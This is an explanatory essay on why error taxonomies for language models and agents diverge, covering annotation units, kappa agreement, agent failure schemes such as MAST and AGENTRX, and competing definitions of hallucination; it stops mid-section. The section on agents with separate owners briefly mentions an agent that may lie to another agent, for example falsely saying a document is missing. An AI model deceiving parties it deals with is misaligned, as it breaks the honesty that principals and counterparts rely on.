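# Why error taxonomies for language models keep fragmenting and how they could converge

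## What an error taxonomy is and what it can sort by

An error taxonomy for language models is a set of named and defined categories for sorting the mistakes these models make. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt, the input a user or developer gives it. When it also runs searches, edits files or operates other software, people call it an agent. Researchers in language processing, human-computer interaction and AI safety all publish error taxonomies, often for the same models, but their categories seldom match.

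An error taxonomy sorts failure events. A failure event is one concrete instance of a model or agent going wrong, before anyone has labelled it. A wrong date in one summary is a failure event, and someone who sorts many such events may conclude that the model is generally weak with dates. Annotators, who may be people or other models, sort the events using a codebook, which contains written definitions and boundary rules for the categories. According to Tai and Li's *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a codebook usually gives each category a definition, criteria for including and excluding cases, and examples.

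Annotators also need to know the unit of annotation, which is the piece of text each label applies to. The choice of unit changes the error counts. If a reply contains three wrong numbers, an annotator who marks word spans records three errors, while one who marks whole replies records one. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice of unit the major challenge in identifying errors and leaves it open because the right unit depends on the task.

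Error taxonomies are useful because a score hides how a model fails. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue that most evaluation selects the best model without characterising how good it is. A taxonomy helps with that characterisation. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers, drawn from 83 models and 35 datasets, and grouped the diagnoses into 17 categories. They then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, Flash and Pro. Pro's average score was 4.8% higher, but a developer can learn little from that. The breakdown showed that Pro made far fewer calculation errors and left fewer arguments incomplete, so a customer whose work involves no calculation might reasonably buy Flash, which is cheaper.

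The same method can test a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. On three benchmarks known for requiring reasoning, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. In these cases, models miscalculated, miscounted or left out something the question required. That figure depends on the taxonomy, because classifying miscalculation as a reasoning error would lower it for the same answers.

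Labels can also help identify a fix. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by whether rewording the question ever produces the right one, because when it does, a simple change of prompt is far more likely to help. Hospitals and regulators that collect incident reports also need categories so that they can count similar incidents together and decide which report to read first.

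### Causes, consequences and what comes between

Engineers who build dependable computer systems faced the problem of sorting failures decades ago, and their vocabulary is still useful. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which means that someone has to judge what the cause was.

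A fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and the resulting error may never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it. The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at every level, since the failure of one component is a fault for the larger system that contains it. If an agent misreads a price in one step, the next step may process the false number correctly and still produce a wrong order.

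Language model researchers usually use "error" to mean what engineers call a failure, something wrong in the text or action a model produces. An error taxonomy may sort failures, faults (the causes of failures), or both under one heading, and readers cannot tell which from its title.

Avižienis and colleagues classify a failure from several viewpoints, including whether the content or the timing was wrong, whether the system warned its users, and how severe the consequences were. They classify faults separately, from eight viewpoints. Because each failure is classified from every viewpoint, the same failure can be recorded as both a content failure and a catastrophic one. They also allow that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since a system may meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users.

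Van Miltenburg and colleagues similarly distinguish the product of a text-writing program, the text itself, from the process that made it, and they restrict error analysis to the product. One reason is that product categories allow a fair comparison between systems that work in entirely different ways. The other is that readers often can't tell from the text alone what caused an error. Suppose a match report credits a player with one goal when the player scored three. The program may have garbled its data, or the data may have recorded only one goal, in which case a perfect program would have written the same sentence.

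I would not be able to tell from a single output, in other words; but the argument reaches no further than that.

A claim about the process that produced an error needs evidence beyond the faulty text itself. Additional outputs can provide that evidence. In their rewording test, for example, Kim and colleagues ask the same question many times in different words.

### One wrong dose under four labels

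These distinctions give four ways to sort errors. An output-based scheme sorts them by what is visibly wrong in the text or action. A mechanism-based scheme sorts them by what inside the model or system produced them. A harm-based scheme sorts them by the damage they do or could do, and to whom. A user-based scheme sorts them by how users notice and experience them.

A 70-year-old patient pastes the leaflet for a prescribed drug into a chat and asks how much to take. The leaflet lists 5 mg once a day for people over 65. The model replies fluently and without hedging that the dose is 10 mg once a day.

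The patient in this example is invented, but the mistake is realistic. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that ChatGPT said patients could take ainovirine, an HIV drug, with or without food, when the official instruction is to take it on an empty stomach. Models can also make mistakes when the right document is in the prompt. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) collected 171 questions from surgical patients practising wound care and put them to seven models. Adding the full procedure and a clinically vetted handout reduced the average error rate from 68% to 55%. The 55% shows how often models can err with the document present, but it doesn't measure how often they disregard it, because many of the questions depended on things no handout could settle, such as which object the patient was holding.

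The wrong dose is easiest to sort by output. The annotator checks the reply against a reference, in this case the leaflet, and labels the error "contradicts the source" or perhaps "wrong number". Many researchers would label it "hallucination", a disputed term for output that is false or unsupported.

The mechanism is harder to identify, because several mechanisms would produce the same reply. *Task Matters* (2025) deals with context-memory conflict, in which the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. If 10 mg is the usual adult dose, the model may have used that learned figure instead of the one in the leaflet. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) notes that models more often ignore relevant facts as a prompt grows longer, especially facts in the middle. To tell these two mechanisms apart, a developer could try moving the dosing passage to the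 top of the prompt. If the reply becomes correct, the passage's position is the more likely cause. If the model still answers 10 mg, and also does so without the leaflet, the learned figure is more likely. One run of each prompt would not be enough, because identical prompts can produce meaningfully different answers, as *User Beware* warns in a discussion of dosing for kidney patients.

To assign the harm label, the annotator has to know the drug. Doubling the dose of a mild antihistamine may make the patient drowsy, while doubling the dose of a blood thinner could cause a dangerous bleed. The scheme also has to specify whether the label records actual or possible harm, since this patient may never have swallowed the tablet.

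The user-based label depends on who is reading. Engineers would call this event an unsignaled failure because the system gave no warning, but that term describes only the system's side. A pharmacist would probably question the number, whereas the patient, who asked because the leaflet was hard to follow, has little reason to doubt it.

| Basis | Question | Label for the wrong dose | Evidence needed |
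|---|---|---|---|
| Output | What is wrong in the reply? | Contradicts the source | The reply and the leaflet |
| Mechanism | What produced it? | Learned dose overrode the leaflet, or the model missed the passage | Further runs, or a look inside the model |
| Harm | What damage could follow, and to whom? | Possible overdose of the patient | The drug, the patient's health, what the patient did |
| User experience | How did the user meet it? | Unnoticed, with no warning | The user's own account or behaviour |

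The labels are compatible, as changing one fact at a time shows. If the drug were a vitamin instead of a blood thinner, the harm label would change but the output label would not. If the reply told the patient to check the figure against the leaflet, the patient might catch the mistake, but its cause would be the same. If the leaflet were not in the prompt, the reply would no longer contradict a supplied source, but the danger to the patient would be just as great. A team repairing the model and a team protecting patients therefore have good reason to sort this event differently.

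### How far annotators agree

On any of these bases, a taxonomy is of little use if two people with the same codebook file the same events differently. Researchers usually check by having two annotators label the same items independently. They then compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

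*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 of them and "request" for 50, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.70. One annotator uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 for statements plus 0.7 × 0.6 for requests, or 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the pair achieved only about a third of the agreement available beyond chance.

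The gap widens when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of the items are statements. Two annotators who ignored the items and wrote "statement" at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Error annotation often produces high raw agreement but a much lower kappa, because most items tend to fall into a few categories. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, three of its authors sorted 127 apparent model mistakes into genuine errors, bad or ambiguous test questions, and format mismatches. Each chose "genuine error" for roughly 80% or more of the items. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86.6% to 92.1% of the items, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.74.

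Calculating agreement separately for each category shows where annotators disagree, and Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend looking at it when one outcome is rare. The totals in *On the Limits of Scale* can be used to calculate it for the pair of annotators with the lowest kappa. One annotator chose "bad or ambiguous" for 17 items and the other for 26, and they both chose it for 13 of the same items. Their agreement on that category was about 60%, compared with 92% for genuine errors. Their overall agreement of 86.6% mostly reflects their agreement on genuine errors.

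Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on nearly everything, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that some researchers also report an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when the data are very lopsided. A low kappa in such a sample may mean that it held too few of the rare cases to show whether the annotators can tell the categories apart, rather than that they were careless.

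A high agreement value doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. The value also depends on both the coders and the codebook. Tai and Li cite a codebook for sorting political statements about European summits, whose original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original coders evidently relied on some knowledge that the codebook did not include.

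### Which differences are avoidable

Two taxonomies that sort by different bases will classify the wrong dose differently, and merging them would lose information. Other disagreements lack that justification. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* classifies the mistaken food advice for ainovirine as a factual error but another model's mistaken advice on antacids as a hallucination. The antacid advice gave a gap of two hours where guidelines require four. Both instructions contradict official guidance, and it is hard to see what the separate names add.

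Sometimes one label mixes two bases for sorting errors. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, raters judged whether instructions contained "harmful or incorrect information". A poor rating on that item could mean a trivial error or a dangerous one, and telling them apart requires going back to the instructions.

Some errors also fit more than one category equally well, even when a taxonomy sorts on a single basis. Van Miltenburg and colleagues imagine a sports report that gives player A two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. An annotator can make the sentence true by correcting either the number or the name, so the mistake can count as a number error or a name error. One existing scheme settles such cases with a fixed order of preference that puts names before numbers. The order is arbitrary, but annotators who share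 it will produce counts that others can compare.

Any case for making error taxonomies converge depends on how much of their variety comes from different purposes and how much from names, units and boundary rules that researchers could easily share. Only the avoidable differences are worth removing.

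## How a taxonomy is built and why two teams end up with different ones

Researchers who classify agent failures usually collect failed runs, choose a unit of annotation, freely describe what they see, merge and split the descriptions into categories, write a codebook, measure agreement, and then freeze the result. Every step includes a decision that another competent team could make differently.

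Much of this work responds to MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST covers systems in which several agents share a task, for example when one writes code and another tests it. In the latest version, the team derived 14 failure modes from 150 traces, each the log of one complete run. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. The three groups of failure modes are system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. Other teams have since adapted MAST, mapped their own categories to it, or explained why it did not suit them.

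### Collecting the failures

A team can only create categories for failures it has seen. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) shows how much the source of those failures matters by applying one codebook to 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs.

| Failure | Share in research papers | Share on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
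| External tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0% | 5.4% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Any failure during execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |

If the team had read only research papers, it would have found no badly formatted inputs and had no reason to create a category for them. If it had used only GitHub, it would have found eight planning failures among 1,196, few enough to merge into a broader category.

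The figures don't show that planning rarely fails in practice. When an external service breaks, a developer gets an error message to paste into a bug report, whereas a poor plan may leave nothing to report. The search may also have widened the gap, since its terms included "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool". Li and colleagues reweighted the GitHub projects and left out the ten largest, and the excess of execution failures stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points. It also persisted when they compared GitHub with only the 22 empirical studies of language model agents. A handful of unusual projects therefore did not create the gap, but the checks cannot show whether planning failures were rare or just unreported.

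The categories also depend on the kind of task. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) assigns one main cause to each of 170 failed runs from 11 task settings. In a simulated online shop, a third of the failures happened because the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted, and none because a safety rule or access restriction blocked it. In a system for open-ended web and file tasks, such blocks caused about 20% of the failures, and missing information from the user caused none. A team that studied only one of these settings would probably have left out one of the two categories.

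Most teams collect only failed runs, which can make harmless mistakes look like causes of failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They built their taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, then annotated 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both groups. A wrong framing of the question that persisted despite correction appeared in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. The failed debates alone could not have shown which of these two categories was closely related to the outcome.

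### Choosing the unit

An agent's run may last dozens of steps and go wrong at several of them. Pitre and colleagues allow several labels per debate. Li and colleagues cut each bug report into "episodes" with one fault each and label every episode. Barke and colleagues label a run by its critical failure, which they define as the first failure that the agents do not recover from.

Annotators for Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of the system for web and file tasks, but the published distribution of causes includes only 44 of them, one per run. A team that counted every failure would record nearly seven times as many events from the same logs, and there is no reason to expect the causes to appear in the same proportions.

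Even two teams that want a single label per run can choose different steps. Barke and colleagues describe a run that another group had annotated for an earlier dataset, marking a failure by the web-browsing agent. The agent in charge then recovered by switching to a file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only after a later error involving an invented file or path. Both annotations identify a real mistake, but they differ on whether a mistake still counts as the cause once the system has recovered from it.

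The unit probably also influences which categories exist. Pitre and colleagues found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of the failed debates, which makes this their most common broad category. The nine categories in *AGENTRX* include no equivalent. Every critical failure is by definition one that the agents did not recover from, so a category for failed recovery would apply to every labelled event and could not help tell them apart.

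### From free descriptions to categories

Barke and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from their material. Three annotators read the runs step by step and wrote a short description of every failure and a reason for it before any categories existed. They still had to start with a definition of failure, which was any point at which the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome. Cemri and colleagues instead counted a failure when the whole system missed its task objective. An agent that loses ten steps and then succeeds has failed only under the first definition.

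Other teams start with more structure. Pitre and colleagues fixed six broad dimensions in advance and had a language model propose the finer labels. Li and colleagues wrote their first codebook from research papers and then tested it on GitHub, adding a type only when several records showed a mechanism that fit no existing category. This order may have affected the result, because planning failures were already in the codebook when broken tools had to meet that test. If the team had started with GitHub, planning failures would have had to meet it instead. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not try the reverse order.

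To check whether their categories match what people notice unprompted, Pitre and colleagues asked annotators to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy. 93.4% of the errors the annotators described could be mapped to one of its detailed labels. This is good evidence of coverage but much weaker evidence that the categories are the natural ones, because a taxonomy with quite different boundaries could cover the same descriptions equally well.

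A team's purpose has the most influence when the team merges and splits labels. Li and colleagues merged labels that named the same mechanism, and split similar-looking failures if they differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. Their example is a failed tool call. If the agent invented an argument, the agent is responsible. If the request was valid but the service was down, the cause lies outside the agent. If the service returned a malformed reply and the agent never checked it, both the service and the agent contributed.

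An engineer has good reason to keep these cases apart. Li and colleagues sampled 50 episodes and could see how developers had fixed 17 of them. All ten failures with external causes had fixes outside the agent, while developers fixed four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself. The numbers are small, but they suggest the split is useful for repair. A researcher who studies what users notice might sensibly merge all three cases, since in each the user sees an unfinished task.

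How finely to divide failures is mostly a matter of taste or convenience. Li and colleagues ended up with 65 types, while Barke and colleagues had nine. Pitre and colleagues subdivided any label with more than 600 entries, a threshold that has no basis in the failures. They also scored their taxonomy on whether each category covered at least 5% of the runs. Li and colleagues' third-largest type covers 5.3% of their records, so most of the 62 smaller types would fail that test.

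Even a single team can produce different taxonomies over time. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, apparently an earlier abstract of the MAST study, lists 18 failure modes in four groups. MAST has 14 in three groups, without the earlier group for "organizational breakdowns."

The top-level groups vary for similar reasons. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) survey taxonomies of multi-agent failures in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* and find that they group failures by the part of the system that broke down, by the stage of the task, or by how a failure begins and spreads. They conclude that the lack of a widely accepted framework makes studies harder to compare. Greyling, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), groups failures by layer of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) so that engineers know which layer to repair. Li and colleagues avoid choosing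 a single grouping by recording responsibility, mechanism, stage and capability separately for each GitHub failure.

### Writing the codebook and measuring agreement

Category names leave room to classify the same failure in different ways. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". They classify this as a verification and feedback failure because the agent did not notice that its action had no effect. MAST has a failure mode for repeated steps. Under Li and colleagues' rules, repeated failed retries belong to self-regulation, the agent's ability to monitor and correct itself. *AGENTRX* has no category for repetition, so an annotator would probably choose the one for misreading a tool's output.

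Boundary rules settle such cases within a team, but each team writes its own. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure if the agent cannot come up with an alternative, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but overlooks that nothing changed. Li and colleagues assign a failure to the stage where the defect entered if the evidence shows it, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. Under this second rule, a more detailed log could move the same failure to an earlier stage, so two teams could apply the rule correctly and still disagree because one had better records.

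Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the labelling rules, as Li and colleagues' figures show. In their pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they attribute largely to unclear boundaries and different readings of the finer categories. They then revised the codebook and boundary rules and froze the protocol. Later, a second annotator practised on separate examples and labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from the literature without seeing the earlier labels.

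| What the annotators labelled | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the task | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Agent capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The pilot helps explain why separate teams diverge. Coders on the same project, using the same draft codebook, reached a level of agreement only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Teams that write their boundary rules independently would probably agree no better with each other on the same failures, although none of these studies tested that.

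Teams can also respond differently to a low pilot kappa. Li and colleagues made their rules clearer. Another team might have merged the categories that coders confused, which would also have raised agreement but left a coarser taxonomy. The better response depends on whether anyone needs the distinction between those categories, which kappa doesn't measure.

Kappa also cannot rank the finished schemes. Barke and colleagues report an average of 0.89, well above any figure in the table, but their annotators chose among nine categories instead of 65. They also measured agreement on 30 runs from the same three settings they had used to develop the categories. Cemri and colleagues measured their 0.88 on 15 traces. Independent coders who have only the published codebook may agree much less, as in Tai and Li's example of the European summits.

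### Deciding when to stop

Teams usually stop revising a taxonomy when new material stops producing new categories, a point called saturation. Barke and colleagues stopped at nine categories on this basis. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, merged and refined their labels until saturation and arrived at 20 failure modes in four categories. Li and colleagues stopped at 65 types, when another pass through their records showed that every recurring failure fit an existing type. Saturation evidently depends on the material collected and on how readily a team merges categories. It shows that a list covers the material it was built from, but other lists may cover that material too.

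Testing a frozen taxonomy on new failures is a better check. Li and colleagues searched for studies published between July 2025 and September 2026 and extracted 69 failures. All but one, a case of "context collapse", fitted an existing type. The result is encouraging, but it is easier to achieve with 65 types, some of them general codes for failures whose details are unknown. One such catch-all category already held 6.4% of the GitHub failures. The new failures also came only from research papers, so the test is weak evidence of how well the taxonomy fits failures that developers have reported on GitHub since 2025.

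### How much of agent failure fits MAST

Li and colleagues also matched their 65 failure types to MAST's 14 modes and found that 63% of the GitHub episodes belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. All 14 MAST modes had at least one counterpart among the 65 types, though MAST has finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

To check the matching, they judged 50 random episodes individually. They found that 39 had no place in MAST, compared with 33 under the type-by-type matching. The two methods agreed on only 36 episodes, or 72%, when chance alone would produce about 59% agreement. These totals give a kappa of only about 0.32, so the figure of 63% depends on an unreliable judgement. Two categories can correspond by definition even when many of the failures filed under one would not fit the other.

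Four of the nine categories in Barke and colleagues' taxonomy do not appear in MAST: invalid tool calls, requests for which the agent has no tool, blocks by safety rules or access restrictions, and system failures such as an unreachable service. Yet when they ran their automatic diagnosis on 1,022 MAST traces, only 7.6% received one of those four labels.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Barke and colleagues examined the kind of runs MAST was made for, while Li and colleagues examined bug reports that often described broken services. The human labels in *AGENTRX* support this explanation. The four categories account for about 7% of failures in a set drawn mostly from MAST's own traces, 14% in a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, and 30% in the system for web and file tasks. The 7.6% is also approximate, because the automatic diagnosis chose the same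 category as the human annotators in only 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the setting. Anyone reporting how much a taxonomy covers therefore needs to name the collection of failures it was tested on.

### What changed when MAST moved

Some later teams had to depart from MAST. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents with separate owners, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent. These agents share no goal by which to judge the outcome, and they may reach a deal even though one of them lied. The team therefore had to judge each agent by the interests and instructions of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They also had to compare what agents said with logs of what they had done, because an agent that wrongly says a document is missing may be mistaken or lying.

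Even so, some of its 20 failure modes may be unnecessary. Of the study's 488 scenarios, 374 are cooperative, meaning that the agents have different information but want the same result. One failure mode in these scenarios is accepting another agent's claim without checking it, which overlaps with MAST's verification group. Shekkizhar and colleagues organized their categories by stage of the interaction, from finding a partner to filing the result. That was reasonable, but they could have kept MAST's groups and added categories for conflicts of interest.

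Dong and colleagues edited MAST to study single agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and published a table showing what happened to its categories. With only one agent, they had to drop failures such as disobeying an assigned role. They also had to account for clicking on the wrong part of the screen, which MAST does not explicitly cover. They kept the failure modes for violating the task specification and for stopping too early.

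Other edits were optional. Dong and colleagues split MAST's mode for repeated steps by whether the agent lacked an alternative plan or ignored feedback. After they excluded runs that the benchmarks had scored wrongly, 122 failures remained, of which 20 were planning loops and 36 were repeated actions that ignored feedback. MAST would probably place most of these 56 failures, 46% of the total, under one heading. The split may help a developer, but it requires a judgement about why the agent repeated itself. Two language models that independently applied the full set of diagnoses reached a kappa of only 0.41.

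The reverse happened with another MAST mode, in which agents do not know when a task should end. Dong and colleagues merged it into stopping too early, although such an agent may just as easily continue too long.

Barke and colleagues built new categories instead of editing MAST. Some of their runs involve a single agent, so MAST's group for misalignment between agents could not have applied to every run. But their subject did not require one label per run. They could also have added the four categories MAST lacked and kept its names where the meanings were close.

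MAST sometimes needs no changes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In the first, agents dropped a correct minority view under criticism, which fits the category for misalignment between agents. In the second, a confident estimate rested on unchecked evidence, which fits the verification category. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint, which matches no single failure mode, so the paper names the closest one and says the fit is imperfect. Readers can still compare all three cases with other work that uses MAST.

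### A code-error taxonomy in new languages

The line between forced and free changes is easiest to see in programming, where the rules of each language are explicit. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, set out to reuse an existing taxonomy of errors in code written by language models. Liu and colleagues had built it from 728 solutions to exercises on the website LeetCode. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos applied it to 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that would not compile, meaning that the computer could not translate them into runnable form, or that failed while running. They listed the changes they made, and the main ones for compilation errors were these:

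| Change | Forced or free | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removed labels for LeetCode's templates | Forced | The new programs do not use LeetCode's templates |
| Added two categories for Rust | Forced | Rust has its own rules on memory ownership and types |
| Added "missing public class" for Java | Forced | The Java programs needed such a class to compile |
| Added "missing imports" | Forced by the sample | The error was common and had no category |
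| Merged invalid operators with mismatched parameter types | Free | Both involve types that do not match |
| Removed "missing delimiters" | Free | It was narrower than the other categories |
| Removed "syntax error" | Free | It overlapped with narrower categories |

The results support the forced changes. The two Rust categories cover about 23% of Rust's compilation errors, and the automatic classifier used them almost exclusively for Rust. "Missing imports" accounts for 57% of compilation errors in C++. LeetCode supplies common libraries, which is presumably why a taxonomy built on its exercises had no category for missing imports.

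The optional merger matters just as much for anyone reading the totals. The combined category for mismatched types is the largest in both Java and Rust, at 43% of compilation errors. To compare it with Liu and colleagues' figures, a reader has to add two of their categories together, which is possible because Nogueira and colleagues published the change. Removing "missing delimiters" is harder to undo because the new labels do not show where those errors went.

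### Why teams keep starting again

Subject matter explains some new taxonomies, but researchers also have a career interest in producing them. Li and colleagues list their taxonomy first among three contributions, and Barke and colleagues include theirs among four. Pitre and colleagues describe theirs as the first, to their knowledge, to focus on communication in debates between models. Nogueira and colleagues reused a taxonomy but do not list the reuse among their contributions, which are the size of their analysis, the description of error types and a test of feedback.

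This pattern suggests that researchers expect credit for creating a new scheme but little for applying an old one. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured how reviewers or employers treat the two. The reason given in the papers, that existing schemes lacked needed categories, is at least partly correct. But it better explains why a team would add categories than why it would also rename and regroup the ones that already worked.

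Wanting to be first may also lead teams to narrow the scope of new schemes. The first taxonomy for debates, or for agents with separate owners, is easier to publish than the first for agents in general, and a narrow scope gives a team a reason not to adopt another team's categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* calls its scheme complementary to MAST, and Li and colleagues say the same of theirs. Both descriptions may be right, but they don't establish how much the schemes overlap. Li and colleagues tried to measure the overlap, but their two methods disagreed on 14 of 50 episodes.

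The time labelling takes is another obstacle. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 runs. Labelling them again under MAST might have taken as long, and would have produced a comparison instead of a new result. Unless the same runs are labelled under both taxonomies, nobody can tell whether the new one is better for diagnosing failures than the one it replaces. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own taxonomy. They call for studies that apply different schemes to the same failures and compare their reliability and the repairs they lead to.

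## Sorting by what is wrong in the output

Researchers in language processing mostly sort errors by what is wrong in the output, and hallucination is the category they dispute most. Whether an output counts as an error depends on what it is compared with. Everyone checks a miscalculation against the same arithmetic, but researchers have checked for hallucination against the source document, the real world and the model's training data, and many don't say which they used. The same sentence can therefore count as a hallucination under one of these references but not another.

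### How the meaning widened

The word "hallucination" once had a favourable sense. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, trace it to image processing in 2000, where it described a program that generates new pixels to sharpen a picture. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher, used it in a blog post about a network that wrote non-existent web addresses.

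Translation researchers gave "hallucination" a narrow technical meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that small changes to an input sentence could make a system produce a translation unrelated to it. Anyone who reads both languages can spot this failure without knowing whether the translated sentence is true.

Summarization researchers kept the source as the reference but lowered the threshold for calling something a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts anything in a summary that the article does not support, even if it is true. By that standard, more than 70% of one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Over 90% of the hallucinations that added outside information were also false, so it made little practical difference whether "hallucination" meant "unsupported" or "false".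 The distinction matters more as models learn more. Even in 2020, the models first trained on large amounts of general text had the highest share of true additions.

When someone asks a chatbot a question without attaching a document, the annotator has no source text and can only check the answer against facts about the world. According to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, the term "hallucination" gained most of its popularity after the launch of ChatGPT, when people used it for factual mistakes in general. Researchers have since extended it to agents, so trying to click a button that isn't on the page may also count.

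Other professions have added their own meanings of "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) includes a definition from a legal setting that requires false references in content that looks accurate. Another, from academia, covers cases where a model uses a source other than the one the user requested without saying so, even though the information may be entirely correct.

### Four ways to split the category

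Most later work starts from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which summarization researchers were using by 2020. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied it across many language tasks. The survey defines hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. In the survey's example, a news article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials contains an extrinsic one, because the article doesn't mention China. Ji and colleagues note that such an addition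 may be true and even helpful.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argue that this split suits systems built for a single task better than general assistants. They divide hallucinations by what the output is checked against. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is a factual contradiction. Blaming the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, is a factual fabrication. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, from the text the user supplied, or from the model's own reasoning.

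The faithfulness group includes errors that few people outside the field would call hallucinations. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. The statement is true, but the model ignored the instruction. In another, the model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

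*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses three categories instead: output that diverges from the user's input, output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier, and output that conflicts with established world knowledge. *Drowzee* (2024) adopts the scheme and illustrates the second category with a conversation in which the model starts confusing two people it has been discussing.

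The two surveys use "context" for different things. Huang and colleagues define a context inconsistency as a conflict with text the user supplied, while Zhang and colleagues define a context conflict as a conflict with the model's own earlier words. Matching categories by name would therefore pair the wrong ones.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changed the reference again. It criticises both surveys for confusing hallucination with factuality. It keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, but redefines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 says, in December 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The answer is out of date, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. Now suppose a user supplies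 a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", it has named the real host city, but it has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document.

The table applies all four schemes to the two summary sentences, assuming that the claim about China is true and appeared in the training data.

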